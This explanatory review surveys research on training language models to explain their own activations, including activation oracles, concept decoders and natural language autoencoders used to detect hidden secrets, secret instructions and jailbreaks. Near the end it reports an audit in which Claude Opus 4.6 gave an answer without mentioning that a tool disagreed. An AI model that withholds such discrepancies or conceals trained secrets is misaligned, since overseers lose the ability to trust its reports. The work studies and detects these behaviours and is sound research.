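Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so a label that was right at the start may be wrong by the end. In the essay *Introspective Interpretability*, Li calls producing enough labels one of the main obstacles to larger-scale training. Researchers could update the labels continuously as the model changes, update them occasionally, or keep the old ones and hope the model doesn't change much.

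Guo and colleagues found that old labels can work surprisingly well. They added a second term to the loss:

loss = explanation loss + λ × change in behaviour

The second term penalizes the model when its ordinary answers move away from the original model's, but they still change somewhat. For example, the original might answer A with a hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. According to the old label, removing the hint would change the answer to B. Although the new model was trained only on such old labels, it tends to predict correctly that its answer would stay the same.

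Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. They found it in questions about hints, in moral judgements of Reddit posts, and in refusals that depend on who the user claims to be. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time respectively. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

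They then used activation patching to test whether the model's answers and explanations depend on the same activations. Patches that shifted the model's answer usually shifted its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. In another experiment, they taught the model answers to nonsense questions without explaining those answers. It still explained 90.5% of them correctly.

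The cause of coupling is less clear. Guo and colleagues think the labels need to agree with the model's current behaviour most of the time. But labels from Llama also worked, even though they agreed with Qwen's own labels on only 53% of examples. The share of correct explanations dropped from 88% to 69%, but the explanations still described Qwen better than they described Llama. An experiment with different learning rates also gave some evidence against the hypothesis. Each model learned only one narrow task, so nobody knows whether old labels would work as well for a broader set of questions.

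In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried a similar penalty while training Qwen3-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its behaviour. The penalty kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions. They still recommend the penalty because it could let developers add self-explanation at the end of training without changing how the finished model otherwise behaves.

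### Questions that need no introspection

An explainer can often give the right answer without any information about the target's internals. Li gives the example of asking which words matter most in "Paris is the capital of". Anyone can guess that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the". If most training questions are like this, the explainer can do well by learning what a sensible person would say.

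The patching results show how large this effect can be. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen explainer to predict the effect of inserting an activation vector *v* without giving it the vector. It got 59.9% right, compared with 64.0% for the Qwen explainer that was given *v* and 54.1% for the Llama explainer that was given it. So most of Qwen's advantage over Llama on this task doesn't come from reading the activation.

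Part of the score probably comes from patterns in the data. The output nearly always changed when researchers patched the later layers at the listed answer that fitted the other sentence ("Italy", in the example above). An explainer can learn this pattern without interpreting any vector.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found the same problem in research on models without special training. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations. After seeing some examples in its prompt, the model could tell which group a new sentence belonged to, which looked like evidence that it could monitor its activations. But a simple classifier that Singh and colleagues trained on the word embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well. When they shuffled the labels used to define the groups, so that the groups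 no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the model did hardly better than always guessing the larger group.

### The dispute over privileged access

Li defines introspection as "privileged, causal self-consistency". A model is self-consistent if its descriptions of itself match its behaviour or mechanisms. The match is causal if changing one also changes the other. For example, if developers train a medical model to ignore users' guesses, it should stop reporting that those guesses influence its diagnoses. Introspective coupling is some evidence for the causal condition. The match is privileged if the model has an advantage in describing itself over an outside model with the same training and resources. Li lets the outside model see the model's inputs and outputs, because otherwise the model could have this advantage just by running itself several times and observing the results.

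Others define "introspection" more loosely or more strictly. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition, which requires only that an internal state cause the model to describe it accurately. One of their examples is a model that correctly reports its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses each token. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that under this definition, someone who reads a thermometer would be introspecting on their fever. They require a model's report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

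Song and colleagues then tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could tell if their own sampling temperature was high or low. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence nearly always said their temperature was high, and those that had written a factual one said it was low, whatever the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did after reading the same sentence. This is good evidence that these models were guessing from the text, but it is only weak evidence about models trained to explain themselves.

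Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found signs of privileged access without any such training. They asked models to make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

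If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. The models' own explanations gave gains of 30% to 36%. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer, and the gain was 1.7 to 4.3 points lower. The difference is small but appeared in all five model families. But this comparison is easier than the one Li proposes, because the outside model was explaining its own answer and had never studied the original model.

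Karvonen and colleagues ran a stricter test and found no advantage. They built a system that searches responses to real users' prompts for odd behaviour and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30. They turn each of the system's thousands of results into a yes-or-no question about whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

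Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 of these questions about themselves, and on the same number about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. This conflicts with what Li and colleagues found for deleted hints with almost the same pair of models, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why. Privileged access might be fragile. In 2024, Binder and colleagues found that models could predict some of their own behaviour better than outside models could, but saw no such advantage in questions about hints. Alternatively, a model might gain an advantage only after learning how it generally behaves, which takes longer when the questions are more varied.

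The length of the answers may also matter. In the exam questions, a model has to work out which letter it would have chosen without the hint, and it could plausibly do this internally before it starts to write. Many of Karvonen and colleagues' questions concern long responses, which are much harder to work out this way.

Singh and colleagues accept that models explain their own internals better than other models do, but think this follows from the architecture, because a network can already process its own activations while an outside model has to learn to translate them. They argue that introspection in the psychological sense also requires the model to represent its own states *as* its own. A mechanism that outputs "someone changed my activations" whenever a number gets too large could be accurate without representing states in this way.

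This objection matters more for deciding whether models are self-aware than for getting accurate explanations, since an advantage that comes from the architecture is just as useful. The architectural account fits the results on feature descriptions well, because closely related models and better projections both help. It can't explain the results on deleted hints, where the explainer reads only text. On current evidence, a model may have privileged access on some narrow tasks, but showing this for a new kind of question would require testing an equally trained outside model.

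### Describing weight changes and behaviour

Researchers can also train models to report what earlier training did to them. Li and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who trained an adapter (a small set of extra weights) that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its weights differ from the original's. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a similar method. The researchers fine-tune many copies of a model, giving each a known behaviour, such as answering maths questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. They then train a single adapter that makes every copy state its own behaviour, and test it on copies not used to train it.

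These labels are more reliable than descriptions of SAE features because the researchers trained the behaviour into the model themselves. But a deliberately trained behaviour may be easier for a model to report than one that developed by accident.

In a 2025 study that Singh and colleagues call the most carefully controlled positive result, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose products for 100 imaginary people. Each person was assigned random weights for five properties, such as the size or price of a flat, and the model saw only their choices. When asked how much each property counted, the model gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for kinds of product that were not in those examples. It also raised the correlation for preferences the model already had, from 0.46 to 0.71.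 Because the assigned weights were random, the model couldn't have guessed them from common sense. But it may have learned facts about its preferences during training and recalled them later, without observing how it makes a decision.

Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had deliberately put into the model. Training Qwen3-8B on prompt edits also improved its answers to questions about hints, which the training data had not targeted. Before training, the model always said that its answer depended on the user's opinion, whether or not it did. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where the opinion had affected its answer and 9% of those where it hadn't. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on Qwen and only read the conversation, said so in 67% and 12% of these cases, respectively.

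Yes-or-no questions like these are useful mainly for research, since anyone with access to the model could edit the prompt and see what happens. An open-ended explanation could reveal a cause that nobody had thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write such explanations. These helped weaker models predict what the target would do but misled stronger ones, because they often contained confident, specific but false claims about the effects of an edit.

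## Training models to read activations without mechanism-level labels

Li and colleagues trained explainers on SAE descriptions and patching results. Both are slow to produce, and the SAE descriptions are often wrong. Other researchers avoid partial tools by training on the text that produced an activation, the text that follows it, or the activation itself. If this works well enough, people may need partial tools mainly to check explanations, not to train the models that write them.

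### Questions with known answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt developed one such method in *LatentQA* (2024). They train a language model to answer questions about a target model's activations, using conversations in which the answers are already known. A training example might look like this:

1. The target model gets a system prompt (instructions that a developer places before a conversation) to talk like a pirate.
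2. A user asks how to boil an egg, and researchers save the activations at the user's words only.
3. The explainer receives these activations and the question "How will the assistant speak?"
4. The right answer is "Like a pirate."

The explainer does not receive the system prompt, but the activations can still contain the answer because attention heads may have copied it from the system prompt to the user's words. Another language model, which does receive the system prompt, writes the answers. The trained explainer uncovered hidden system prompts better than competing probes, and it improved with more data and larger models.

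Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, a paper that came before the study of prompt edits, trained explainers on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is an explainer that accepts any question about any set of activations. The training data had about a million examples of three kinds:

| Kind of example | Number | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a system prompt | 64,000 | The system prompt |
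| Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive | 336,000 | Existing labelled datasets |
| Predicting the words before or after some activations | 600,000 | The text itself |

The oracle starts as a copy of the target. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and after its second layer, researchers add one of the target's activations, *v*, to the oracle's own activation, *h*, at each placeholder:

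new h = h + |h| × v/|v|

If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 200, the formula shrinks *v* to length 10 before adding it to *h*. Replacing *h* with *v*, as earlier work had done, made the activations at the placeholders grow by a factor of up to 100,000 during training. With the new formula, training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one GPU.

### Secret words and hidden training

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on fine-tuned versions of the target models, although the oracles had trained only on activations from the originals. In one test, researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Karvonen and colleagues told each copy to reveal the word, collected its activations and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

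Another set of models acted on the user's gender but denied knowing it, and the oracle got the gender right 97% of the time. In a third test, Llama-3.3-70B followed encoded instructions that it had learned to keep secret. The oracle recovered 59% of them, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Getting the model to continue a sentence such as "The secret is", which doesn't require activations, worked better than the oracle in this test.

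These are good results for a tool that nobody had adapted to the tests, but they depend on which activations the oracle receives. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions found 4.4% of the secret words when given all the activations in the prompt, and 21.6% when given only the activation at one well-chosen token. In a real investigation, nobody would know in advance which token to choose.

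Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the oracles could identify what a model had learned in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, mixed with ordinary conversations. They asked each model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and gave the oracle the difference. An AI agent read the oracle's descriptions, questioned both models and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about. The agent scored about 2 out of 5 on average, which means it identified the subject but not that the advice was harmful. A method that needs separate tuning for each task did about as well. Higher scores may not have been possible, since five of the six models behaved almost normally outside their subject.

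An oracle might only recover the target's input text and reason about it, which anyone could do by reading the text. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on six facts about each of 100 invented people, such as a favourite food. The target was then given only "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name her favourite food from the activations. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. Because the text contains none of these facts, the oracles must have extracted a little information beyond it.

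### Predicting text through a short list of concepts

An activation oracle does not show which part of an activation led to its answer. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) addresses this by forcing all the information through a short list of concepts. An encoder produces the list from the target model's activations, and a decoder uses the list to answer questions. The decoder is a copy of the target model with some extra trainable weights.

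For an activation *a*, the encoder computes

a′ = E × TopK(Wa + b)

*W* and *b* give each of 32,768 concepts a score. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero, and *E* turns the result back into a list of numbers, *a′*, for the decoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that *a′* only has to be useful to the decoder and doesn't have to equal *a*.

Huang and colleagues first train both parts on passages from the web. They cut each passage into three pieces of 16 tokens, and the target reads the first two. The encoder gets the target's activations from the second piece, and the decoder has to predict the third without seeing the text of the first two:

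loss = −sum over the third piece of log p(next token | third piece so far, a′)

If the passage is a recipe, the decoder will assign "flour" a higher probability when the encoder's concepts indicate that the text is about baking. Training therefore pushes the encoder to select concepts that carry such information. Huang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. The labels come from the target's behaviour, and the dataset keeps only conversations in which the target's answers to several questions consistently imply the same assumption.

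The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't simply pass on the answer and has to find concepts that are useful for many questions. The decoder answers from these concepts without access to the original activations, so a person can look up the concepts behind any answer. That person still needs a description of each concept, which Huang and colleagues got from an automated labelling system similar to those researchers use for SAE entries.

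The bottleneck cost little on questions about users. Huang and colleagues held out gender and age during training and then asked the decoder about both. With at least 36 million tokens of web text, it did about as well as a LatentQA explainer that could read the full activations. Other tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in unusual situations:

- Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When the trick was to present the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder recognized what the model was about to do in 50% of cases. LatentQA and asking the model itself both stayed below 30%.
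- Huang and colleagues also gave the model a secret hint to the value of, say, the 9,973rd prime number. When they asked it about shortcuts, it usually invented a clever calculation. Decoders were much more likely to reveal the hint, but the best results came from removing the bottleneck.
- When they added a direction for a concept such as "oceans" to the activations, the decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or the model itself did.

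The bottleneck hurt the decoder's performance more on a complicated jailbreak that mixes three stories word by word, where removing it more than tripled the share of cases the decoder recognized. A decoder trained with the bottleneck but run without it also beat LatentQA on jailbreaks, although the two had the same design and training data. Huang and colleagues suggest that training with the bottleneck forces the decoder to pick up finer details.

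The concepts stopped improving after roughly 100 million tokens of training data. SAEs with 50 active entries, trained on the same text, kept improving and ended up with more interpretable concepts. Huang and colleagues then trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations, and these levelled off too. Predicting text may be too easy a task for the encoder to keep learning new distinctions from it.

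### Turning activations into text and back

In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which Anthropic published in May, the bottleneck consists of ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder has two parts. The verbalizer, *V*, turns an activation, *h*, into a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, *R*, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Both learn to reduce the reconstruction error:

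loss = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

All activations have length 1 here, so their size plays no role. To report progress, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained, where *h̄* is the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of |h − h̄|²)

A reconstructor that always guesses the average activation, *h̄*, scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the average squared distance between an activation and *h̄* is 0.5, and the reconstructor's average squared error is 0.15, the pair explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variance.

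Both parts start as copies of the target model. Barez and colleagues call the reason for using a model to interpret itself the "privileged access hypothesis" and consider it one of the field's unproven assumptions. The verbalizer still writes nonsense at first, because a language model has never received one of its own later activations in place of a word.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries. They cut texts off at random points and save the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads each text and lists the four or five features that a language model would probably be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start typically explains 30–40% of the variance. Claude writes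 the summaries without seeing the activations, so they are guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that they introduce unknown biases. The method needs no labels from partial interpretability tools, but it still uses these summaries as labels.

After the warm start, nobody supplies any more descriptions. The reconstructor keeps learning by ordinary training on the verbalizer's latest output. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, which tries different outputs and makes the better ones more likely, because its loss depends on which words it happens to write. For the open models, one step works as follows:

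1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each one back into an activation. Suppose the squared errors are 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20.
3. The average is 0.25, so training makes the description with an error of 0.20 more likely and the one with 0.30 less likely.

A penalty on KL divergence limits how far the verbalizer's writing style can drift. The finished autoencoders explain 60–80% of the variance. This percentage rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount.

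The descriptions also became more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and tested them on five tasks where they knew some of what the activations should contain. Scores rose during training for all three models, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, Opus's score rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tests show that training helps, but not that reading activations is better than reading the text.

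Training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 36 hours on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, and raised the variance explained from 38% to 71%. The activation oracle for Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, needed only 90 GPU-hours, though on newer chips.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a bad description

The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, because it depends only on the activation that the reconstructor produces. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code in which "blue teapot" stands for French tax law, and the loss would be just as low as with an accurate description. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. The verbalizer could also achieve a low loss by copying the target's input, because the reconstructor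 is a copy of the target and would produce much the same activation from that text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some copying, but the verbalizer can't copy whole texts because they are longer than its limit of fewer than 500 tokens. They found little sign of a private code, since the reconstructor did almost as well when they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. They credit the warm start for the lack of a code, and expect that enough further training could still produce one.

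Many readable descriptions contain false details. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. A verbalizer could consistently make the same false statement about one kind of activation, and the reconstructor would learn what the statement refers to.

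This objection is right that the loss doesn't require true descriptions, but it doesn't show that false ones are the usual result. The warm start teaches both parts to use words in their ordinary sense, and changing a word's meaning would make reconstruction worse until the reconstructor adapted, so training favors true descriptions at first.

### Variants from 2026

Researchers have already modified the method in several ways. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used it to find out what fine-tuning changes. They took autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for four open models, and gave the verbalizer the difference between two activations at the same token:

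difference = activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original

The verbalizer had trained only on single activations, so the first test checked whether it could handle sums and differences of them. The test used combinations such as "Illinois" − "Chicago" + "Houston", which should give "Texas". With activations taken at the words themselves, 80–87% of the descriptions named the right answer, depending on the model. The descriptions hardly ever mentioned the subtracted word.

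They then tested the method on models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, with 20 words for each of the four original models. Descriptions of the differences revealed most of the words. Additional reinforcement learning on differences improved the results for words left out of that training. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the method works before the fine-tuned model writes anything. On models trained to give harmful advice, it did better than a method without access to activations but worse than the best existing techniques.

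*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trains the target model, instead of the explainer, so that the target's activations are easier to decode. It measures the damage to the target as the increase in its loss on ordinary text compared with a control. The descriptions apply only to the modified model. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) keeps the original design but separately measures how useful, accurate and well written the descriptions are as reconstruction improves.

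### What each kind of supervision rewards

Questions about a known text have definite answers, but someone has to find suitable texts and write the questions. This limits training to a narrow set of topics, such as tone and sentiment, and researchers have to hope that the explainer generalizes from these to hidden goals. The answers also describe the text, which may not match what the activation represents. Even if the activation at "egg" no longer carries any information about pirates, the label is still "Like a pirate", so training rewards the explainer for guessing it.

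Training explainers to predict text requires no questions, and the web has almost unlimited examples. This training also makes explainers better at answering questions. Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles trained on 400,000 examples each, and the one that used text prediction for 60% of its examples did better on most tests than the one trained only on questions.

But this training rewards anything that helps predict the text, including the explainer's own reasoning. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the work on oracles, a target model's activations encode several clues about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle might combine the clues and report "Irish" as if the target had already done so. Predictive concept decoders have the same weakness in their first stage of training, because they are trained to predict the next word on the web page rather than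 what the target would have written. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match the target's predictions, but the concepts stopped improving earlier.

Reconstruction is the only one of these objectives that depends directly on what is in the activation. Its training data is almost as plentiful as that for text prediction, since any text produces activations. But it weights information by size instead of importance. Suppose an activation of length 1 includes a component of length 0.1, at right angles to the rest, that represents "this is a test". Leaving it out adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error, so training puts little pressure on the verbalizer to mention it, even if it changes everything the target does next.

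An autoencoder does have one advantage over an oracle, which is that it doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that if a researcher asks an oracle whether the target model represents a user as Russian, the question suggests an answer. A verbalizer has no such cue and may mention something nobody thought to ask about.

Reconstruction seems less valuable as preparation for answering questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalizers from four stages of training for Opus 4.6 and trained each on the LatentQA questions. All of them did better than a copy of Opus trained only on the questions. But the version from the warm start, before any reinforcement learning, sometimes did better than the later ones, so much of the benefit came from learning to write summaries.

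PastLens uses a simpler task, in which a model learns to take an activation and reproduce up to 50 of the tokens that came before it. Models prepared this way often performed about as well as the verbalizers and cost less to train. After two or three million examples, however, they ignored the questions in one test and tried to reproduce the earlier text instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder is not currently the most practical starting point for an oracle.

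Two experiments tested whether partial tools would improve this kind of training. Karvonen and colleagues collected about 45,000 descriptions of SAE features for Qwen3-8B, keeping only those that passed an accuracy test, and turned them into 180,000 yes-or-no training questions. They also trained the oracle to predict which texts activate a feature most. The oracle got much better at describing SAE features and slightly better at some classification tasks, but its scores on the secret-keeping and fine-tuning tests barely changed or fell slightly. They left these examples out of the final training data. Huang and colleagues replaced their encoder with a frozen SAE and trained only the decoder. The decoder did poorly on questions about users, so the concepts apparently need to be learned together with the decoder.

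These results suggest that explainers can learn to report what an activation represents without any labels from SAEs. They provide little evidence about other partial tools, because none of the tests measured the effect of changing the activation. An explainer could correctly report that an activation represents the user's nationality even if no later layer uses that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their autoencoders can't currently show how information combines across layers or what algorithm a model uses. They suggest that future verbalizers could also learn to predict the results of patching experiments, and the labels for that would have to come from patching.

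## Checking verbal explanations with partial tools

A natural language autoencoder can describe an activation well enough to rebuild it and still get the facts wrong. In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Qwen2.5-7B processed a text stating that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text gives someone's real name, but it gave that name first as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell.

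Anyone who has the text can catch this mistake. But people mostly want to use an explainer to learn about the model itself, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested or has already chosen an answer, and the text can't confirm claims like these. A false claim can also sound just as convincing as a true one. The claims therefore need checks that don't depend on the explainer, and partial tools can provide several.

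### How often the descriptions are wrong

Researchers have mostly measured errors about the text because they can count those. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare each claim in the resulting descriptions with the document. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or details. For example, one description for a text about Korean historical records got the subject right but cited a chronicle that the text never mentions.

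False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat through training even as the descriptions became more informative. This is a little surprising, because deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so one might expect training to remove false claims. But the difference was clear only on average, and the effect on reconstruction was a weak indicator of whether any single claim was true. Repetition was a better indicator, since a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for their themes and give more weight to details that recur.

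Two later studies also found that reconstruction is a poor test of single claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* replaced specific claims in the Qwen autoencoder's descriptions with false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of these replacements noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, since a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reconstruction scores were near chance at telling a true account from one with a single claim changed, because the two texts are so similar that the reconstructor turns them into almost the same activation.

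*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* measured how useful the descriptions are, and how many of their claims the text supports, for the four open models whose autoencoders Anthropic released. It measured usefulness by having a language model answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, from the description alone.

| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Claims the text doesn't support or contradicts |
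|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

A description can be useful even if most of its claims are unsupported. For example, one that gives the wrong name still shows that the text is about somebody's name. The last column may also overstate the problem, because it includes every claim that the text doesn't state or imply, so a correct claim about what the model was going to write next could count as an error.

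When the same researchers trained new autoencoders for three open models, the descriptions got worse as reconstruction improved. The variance explained correlated with an index of unsupported claims and writing defects at 0.78 to 0.96. This conflicts with the flat rate in the Claude autoencoders, and nobody has established whether the difference comes from the models or the ways of counting.

Part of the trouble may be that ordinary reconstruction rewards a description only for improving the reconstructor's single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but it doesn't improve the best guess, because the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four. The researchers' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has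 it remove the noise. Ruling out up and down then helps. Descriptions trained this way stayed useful, and confabulation increased less.

The autoencoders' starting point matters too. In robustness tests that varied the summaries Claude writes for the warm start, autoencoders could reconstruct activations about equally well while their descriptions differed greatly in plausibility. This held even when Claude deliberately wrote false summaries.

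### Planting a known concept

Researchers can be sure of the right answer if they put it into the activations themselves. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models, using steering directions for 50 words:

direction = activation after "Tell me about [word]" − average activation after the same request with other words

The prompt told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it named the concept. Otherwise, the injection might have made the model write "bread", and the model could then have inferred from its own output that someone had planted the word.

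At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The versions of Claude that Anthropic sells gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, gave false alarms fairly often and showed no net ability to do the task. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also had high false-alarm rates.

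These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%, so a model that reports an injected thought has usually had one. But if a model misses 80% of injections and researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, a "no" only lowers the probability of an injection from 50% to about 44%.

Even a correct report can contain invented details. Opus described one injected concept as "overly intense", but the experiment could verify only that Opus had detected an injection and identified the concept. A model can also detect an injection without identifying the concept. When Lindsey injected the negatives of the directions, Opus often detected the injection, but the words it named followed no visible pattern.

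*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a follow-up by Macar, Yang and colleagues, again found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model played the assistant it had been trained to be, which suggests that the ability comes largely from that training. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights directly on the task and raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 85%.

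Planted concepts can also test a separate explainer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) injected 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. Their basic autoencoder was trained on layer 24, but it named the concepts more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. A version that reads 28 layers at once detected more of them. An explainer can therefore miss a concept just because it reads the wrong layer. It may also do better in these tests than in practice, because researchers choose the strength of an injected concept, and a concept that arises on its own may be much weaker.

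### Agreement with features and attribution graphs

Researchers can check descriptions of natural activations against the results of another tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their descriptions with the SAE features active on the same tokens and found strong agreement overall. But the descriptions tend to be more specific than the features. For example, a feature for Korean history would support a description's theme but couldn't confirm that the text mentions a particular king.

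An explanation's agreement with a feature also doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) looked for SAE features in GPT-2 small that respond to particular names in sentences like the one about John and Mary. With 15 such features removed at once, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. The features that responded most selectively to one name also tended to have less effect on the output. This is one small study of an old model, but earlier ablation experiments would lead us to expect its results, because a network can hold the same information in several places.

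An attribution graph can test a claim about how a model reached its answer. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool disagreed. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to it.

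The graph confirmed this. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus was still reading the problem. When it wrote the final answer, it attended to both this earlier result and the tool's 492, but more strongly to the earlier result. This is good evidence because the graph estimates which features influenced the answer, while the verbalizer receives only one activation at a time.

The descriptions also referred to deception, which the graph didn't test. These references appeared only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but the interpretation of the model's motive still depends on the autoencoder.

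### Editing a description to steer the model

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should point to a change in the activation that alters the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was already planning to end the next one with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor, *R*:

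change = R(edited description) − R(original description)

new activation = old activation + α × |old activation| × change / |change|

Here α sets the strength of the edit. With a large enough α, Opus stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

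The edited description in this test contains the word "mouse", so the change might simply promote that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. Researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, without mentioning odd numbers, and steered with the difference. Opus gave odd numbers more often than after steering in a random direction. However, the behaviour was fragile and doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

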